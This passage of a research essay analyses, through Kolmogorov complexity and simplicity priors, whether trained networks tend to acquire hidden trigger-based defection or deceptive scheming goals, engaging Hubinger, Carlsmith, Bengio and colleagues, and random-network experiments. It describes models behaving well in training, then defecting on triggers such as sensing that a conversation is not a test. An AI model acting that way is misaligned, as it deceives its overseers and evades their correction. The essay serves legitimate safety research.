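Let K(g) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the base policy g. A program for f can run this program and reverse its output on the trigger set, so

K(f) ≤ K(g) + K(T) + c,

where K(T) is the number of bits that specify the trigger set and c is the length of the code that says "reverse the output on the following set".

There are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose the 20-bit trigger's 20 positions out of 100, so naming the positions takes about 69 bits. The required values take another 20 bits, for a total of about 89. This total is the same whether the base policy is a constant or a billion-bit program.

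A cleverer encoding can't shorten the description of most triggers by much. There are fewer than 2⁷⁹ programs shorter than 79 bits, so fewer than one in 900 possible triggers can have a program that short. The exceptions follow a pattern, such as "the first 20 bits are all 1".

A trigger can also shorten a program when it cancels a rare exception already in the base policy, such as refusing a dangerous request, because the program no longer has to specify that exception.

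The figure of 89 bits depends on the language used for the description. By the *invariance theorem*, switching between two general-purpose languages changes any description length by at most a constant, the length of a translator. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that this constant becomes negligible as the object grows if the two languages are fixed in advance, but that for a single given object, a suitable choice of languages can make the difference as large as we like. A language with a built-in command for our trigger would need only a few bits to specify it.

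The same difficulty affects attempts to define description length for networks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that asymptotically optimal description-length objectives exist for training transformers, with guarantees like those for Kolmogorov complexity. These guarantees hold up to an additive constant, which could easily be larger than 89 bits.

### Short descriptions and high sensitivity

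An arbitrary trigger set with the same probability takes far more bits to describe. It consists of 2⁸⁰ strings with no pattern, and specifying them takes about 2⁸⁰ × 21.4, or 2.6 × 10²⁵, bits. But its average sensitivity is only about five times that of the 20-bit trigger.

Parity, in contrast, has a very short program and the highest possible sensitivity. The table gives the number of bits needed to specify a policy once a short program has defined its type.

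| Policy on 100 bits | Bits to specify | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | 0 | 8 |
| Parity | 0 | 100 |
| Copy one bit | 7 | 1 |
| Defect on the 20-bit trigger | 89 | 0.00004 |
| Defect on a single string | 100 | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Defect on a 40-bit trigger | 133 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Defect on an arbitrary set, p = 2⁻²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.0002 |
| Typical random function | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 50 |

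Evidence that networks prefer low average sensitivity therefore does not show that they prefer short descriptions. The two preferences also lead to opposite predictions about Hubinger's retraining scenario, in which a model becomes more selective about when it defects. The 40-bit trigger has lower average sensitivity than the 20-bit one but takes 44 more bits to specify.

### Conditions the model already computes

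The 89 bits specify the trigger in terms of raw input bits, but a trained network computes many other features of its input. If one of a million internal features already indicates whether the trigger condition holds, a program that can refer to those features needs only about 20 bits to identify it, plus the code that reverses the output, as before. If the prior halves with each added bit, going from 89 bits to 20 multiplies the trigger's prior probability by about 6 × 10²⁰.

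More specific conditions take more bits to specify. If the model tracks the date and the trigger is one particular month out of a thousand, the program needs 20 bits to pick out the date from the million features and another 10 to name the month. A trigger that requires two of the features at once takes about 39 bits.

The features also add description length, but they add it to both f and g if the model needs them for ordinary work. So the saving applies to conditions that training already gives the model reason to represent, such as dates, languages, or whether a conversation looks like a test, but not to 20 meaningless bits. Unfortunately, the conditions most useful to a schemer are probably of the first kind.

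### Ten bits of hidden agenda

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use description length to argue against hidden goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would weigh many theories of the data, giving each a prior probability that falls exponentially with its length. A hidden agenda that added ten bits to a theory would divide the theory's prior by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and they expect an elaborate agenda to need many more bits.

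On this accounting, the 89 bits for the 20-bit trigger divide the prior by about 6 × 10²⁶. That would be decisive if no training example contained the trigger, but a few rewarded examples would overcome it. For the idealized learner that assumes 1% of labels are wrong, each triggered example labeled "defect" multiplies the odds in favor of f by 99, so 14 of them outweigh the 89 bits. Real training is less efficient, since the language models that Souly and colleagues trained needed about 250 documents, but both numbers are small.

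Bengio and colleagues add a second penalty. The network that draws conclusions from the theories has limited computing power, so any computation it uses to plan a takeover leaves less for accurate prediction. This penalty affects long plans much more than quick checks like the one for the 20-bit trigger, which a typical string fails after about two bits.

The argument concerns a system with an explicit prior over theories, which ordinary networks don't have. It also assumes that the theory with a hidden agenda is the honest theory plus something extra. Bengio and colleagues say that understanding this threat will take more research.

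### Why deception might need fewer bits

Hubinger rejects the assumption that deception is an addition to an honest model. In his simplified picture, a model consists of a world model, a procedure for planning, and a goal. A well-behaved model and a deceptive one need the same world model and the same planning procedure, because both must understand their situation and perform well. The difference in length therefore comes from the goal:

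length = world model + planning procedure + goal.

The well-behaved model's goal has to specify everything the developers want, while the deceptive model's goal can be anything that concerns the long term, such as collecting gold coins forever. The deceptive model's good behavior in training and its eventual defection both follow from this goal and its knowledge of its situation. It behaves well in training because it may not keep its goal otherwise. Its program contains no list of exceptions, just as a program that has learned to add single digits may not need a new part to compute 10 + 2.

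K(g) + K(T) + c is only an upper bound on K(f), because there may be a much shorter program for f that doesn't contain g. Hubinger concludes that making the developers' objective more complicated lengthens the well-behaved model but not the deceptive one, so the deceptive model is simpler once the objective is complicated enough.

Hubinger argued that a deceptive model needs more computation but not a longer program, because it works out what the developers want while it runs, so its weights don't have to store the conclusion. He was replying to a suggestion that such a model must be more complex because it needs its own goal and a model of training.

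Robert Kirk, commenting on the talk, objected that the deceptive model still needs a representation of the training objective to aim at it. A well-behaved model with the same world model could refer to that representation too, so its goal might not take longer to describe than the deceptive model's. This is a strong objection to the claim that the gap keeps growing with the complexity of what developers want, because both models contain the complicated representation and differ only in what their goals refer to.

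In his talk, Hubinger does consider models that refer to the right objective without spelling it out, but he thinks the reference is hard to get right. He compares them to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is a short way to refer to its mother but fails when the first thing is a human. A reference that works in every situation could take many more bits. Even so, Kirk's objection applies to any reference that the deceptive model must also compute to behave well in training.

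### How much a few dozen bits matter

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals but suspects that the differences are small. He distinguishes simplicity as program length, which Hubinger uses, from simplicity as the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. He prefers the second meaning because parameters are demonstrably limited in training, and an algorithm that uses fewer leaves more for other tasks. Measuring simplicity by parameters also partly answers Belrose's objection to arguments from program length.

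He estimates the possible saving in two ways. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, so leaving one out of the goal saves at most a millionth of the model's capacity. But a schemer has to understand honesty anyway, so his second estimate covers only the extra parameters needed to use a known concept as a goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a code can refer to each with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a well-behaved goal with a code of average length takes at most about 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

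A schemer's advantage in this picture comes from having more goals to choose from. Carlsmith imagines a numbered list of concepts in which the developers' goal is at position 12,634. If any goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100, a simple code would need at most 7 bits to specify it, compared with about 14 for the developers' goal. If scheming requires extra machinery for reasoning about when to defect, that could offset the savings.

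How much such differences matter depends on how they affect training. Fifty bits are a negligible share of capacity, but under a prior that halves with each added bit, they change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and even 7 bits change them by a factor of 128. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that training follows such a prior, so he could agree with Bengio and colleagues on every bit count and still disagree about how much the bits matter.

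Carlsmith also notes that if training strongly favored the shortest goal, regardless of the path training took, a schemer would have the simplest possible long-term goal. That might be to maximize hydrogen, even if training had been entirely about gold coins. He is skeptical of such predictions, and the goals of schemers in stories usually have some connection with training.

Hubinger leaves the size of the gap open, though he would be surprised by a gap of only one or two bits in almost any training setup. He thinks a small change such as combining several models might be enough to reverse a 10-bit advantage for deception, while a 10,000-bit advantage might require developers to rebuild the training process.

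### One trigger and all triggers

A learner that always chose the shortest program that fits the data would choose always-cooperate over every policy with a trigger, however many possible triggers there are. The number of triggers matters if the learner instead draws programs at random, with a probability that halves for each extra bit of program length.

If the always-cooperate policy has a weight of 1, a policy with one particular 20-bit trigger has a weight of 2⁻⁽⁸⁹⁺ᶜ⁾, where c is now the number of bits needed to declare a 20-bit trigger. There are about 2⁸⁹ such policies, so their combined weight is about 2⁻ᶜ. The 89 bits cancel because they only identify which trigger it is. The odds of having some 20-bit trigger are about 1 to 1,000 if declaring a trigger takes ten bits, and 1 to 8 if it takes three.

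Random training data do little to change this. Suppose triggers can have any number of bits from 1 to 100, each number has equal total weight, and the learner sees 100,000 random strings labeled "cooperate". These examples remove only about 17% of the triggers' combined weight, mostly from triggers with 16 bits or fewer. Most of the remaining weight belongs to triggers with so many bits that random strings would almost never set them off. Those triggers matter only if something in deployment makes their conditions common.

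Ten bits can encode 1,024 different additions to a theory. If all of them produced a hidden agenda, their combined prior would equal the honest theory's, apart from the bits needed to declare an addition. If only one did, the prior for a hidden agenda would be 1,024 times smaller. So the prior probability of some hidden agenda depends on what share of the possible additions would produce one.

In the toy model that share is 100%, since any choice of positions and values gives a trigger. It is presumably tiny for an agenda that could achieve something. A model that defects on 20 random bits cannot time its defection for moments when it would succeed, and very few of the 2⁸⁹ triggers coincide with such moments. The count makes some exception fairly likely under this kind of prior, but it gives much less support to a coherent scheme.

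Belrose and Pope reply to counting arguments that the same reasoning would also rule out generalization. This reply is weaker against a count that weights programs by description length. A learner that draws programs according to these weights can generalize very well, and a 20-bit trigger would raise its error rate by only about one in a million. Good performance on test data is therefore compatible with a substantial probability of some hidden trigger.

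A large combined probability for triggered policies also does not make any individual one simple. Carlsmith warns against calling a hypothesis simple merely because it has a high prior, as in calling "the murderer is a man" simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". He calls this "trivial simplicity" and distinguishes it from claims about how short a model's algorithm is.

The number of triggers that fit also matters when the data do reward a trigger. In the earlier example with 250 planted strings, on average about 585 wider triggers, each using 17 of the 20 bits, also fit the training set. Each takes about 80 bits to specify, so it is roughly 640 times as likely as f under the halving prior. A learner that drew programs from this prior would end up with one of the wider triggers about 370,000 times as often as with the planted one.

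### Evidence from random networks

Some experiments suggest that networks favor short descriptions in roughly this way. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) drew 100 million random weight settings for a ten-layer network and recorded the function each computed on all 128 strings of 7 bits. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how much Lempel-Ziv compression, which exploits repeated patterns, shortened its list of 128 outputs. The probability of an individual function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had earlier found a similar exponential bias in ReLU networks, and it hardly depended on how they chose the random weights.

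In the results, the number of functions with score K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, which cancels the fall in each function's probability as K rises. A random network was therefore about as likely to compute *some* complex function as *some* simple one.

Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by using larger random weights in networks with tanh units. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the growth in the number of functions with complexity. After training on 64 of the strings, these networks made far more errors on the other 64 than networks with the full bias did, at least when the target was simple. This is good evidence that the strength of the bias matters for generalization, because most earlier work could not vary it.

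The experiment is less informative about triggers. With only 128 inputs, the rarest possible trigger is a single string with p = 1/128, and specifying it takes 7 bits. Under a 2⁻ᴷ rule, a policy that defects only on that string would be about 128 times less likely than the constant policy. The probabilities of all the functions span about 38 orders of magnitude, so a trend across the whole range is weak evidence about a difference of two orders of magnitude. The theoretical relationship is also an upper bound, so a simple function can still have a low probability.

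With the full bias, the function networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target. As with the min-degree rule, a preference that tends to leave out unsupported exceptions can also leave out exceptions we want the network to learn.

### Compression scores and Kolmogorov complexity

Mingard and colleagues use the Lempel-Ziv score as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable, and report that other complexity measures give similar results. But a compression program finds only certain kinds of pattern. For example, a policy could defect when a standard cryptographic hash of the input, a scrambled 256-bit summary, begins with 20 zero bits. The trigger probability is about one in a million, and a short program can compute the trigger. Yet a compression program would compress the policy's exceptions no better than the arbitrary ones that took 2.6 × 10²⁵ bits to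 specify.

*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) describes two other estimators, which have limits of their own. The Coding Theorem Method runs large numbers of small Turing machines, which are minimal models of a computer, and treats outputs that appear often as simple. The Block Decomposition Method cuts a longer object into blocks and adds up their complexity estimates. The paper cautions that this is not the same as estimating the complexity of the whole object, and the method could easily miss a rule that connects distant blocks.

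Sterkenburg makes a more basic criticism. Every probability distribution corresponds to a code in which likelier objects have shorter descriptions, so any learning method favors simplicity in *some* code. He finds it interesting that networks resemble the distribution behind a popular compression program, and thinks this could be important if real data do too. But he sees little use, or even meaning, in treating that distribution as a stand-in for a universal simplicity prior. It is one particular bias, and researchers still have to learn which data it suits.

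A theorem that bounds a function's probability by its Kolmogorov complexity is often cited to explain the bias, and Carlsmith has a similar worry about it. The summary he read made the theorem seem almost empty, because likely functions get short descriptions once the code can refer to the distribution of random weights. He finds the Lempel-Ziv experiments more substantive, since that code was chosen without reference to networks. I agree, but for the same reason the experiments directly support only a bias toward patterns that Lempel-Ziv compression can find, while Hubinger's argument depends on a bias toward the shortest program.

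### Triggers outside the sample

Researchers can list a function's output for every 7-bit input, but with 100-bit inputs they have to use a sample. Mingard and colleagues define a function by its labels on the training and test inputs alone, so if neither set contains a triggered input, f and g count as the same function. Any probability measured for that function is the combined probability of all policies that agree on those inputs, whether or not they have triggers elsewhere.

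A compression score has the same limitation. On 100,000 random strings, f will probably cooperate every time, producing 100,000 identical symbols, so any compression program will give it the same score as always-cooperate. If exactly one string triggers defection, an ideal code needs about 17 bits to locate it. This is far fewer than the 89 bits that specify the trigger, because the code describes the sampled outputs and not the rule that produced them.

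A measure based on the weights might seem to avoid this problem. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, discuss the *local learning coefficient* λ, which is lower when a solution lies in a broader low-loss region of weight space. For a Bayesian learner with n examples, a region of weights around a solution with average loss ℓ has a posterior weight of roughly

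exp(−nℓ − λ ln n).

The penalty for higher loss grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with log n. The posterior can therefore favor a simple solution when n is small, even if a more complex one fits the data better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution may be misaligned and the complex one aligned. They note that ordinary training does not necessarily find the weights that the posterior favors.

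For example, suppose the wanted policy refuses one request in 2²⁰, while a simpler policy never refuses. If both policies allow for 1% wrong labels and the refusal raises λ by 1, the posterior starts to favor the wanted policy after about 3.5 million examples. If the refusal raises λ by 10, that takes about 41 million. These figures are rough because the formula is a large-n approximation and the values of λ are assumed.

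But λ also depends on the data distribution. If triggered inputs never occur in that distribution, weight changes that affect only the response to them leave the loss unchanged. The coefficient therefore doesn't measure how precisely the weights must be set to preserve that response, and adding a trigger need not raise λ.
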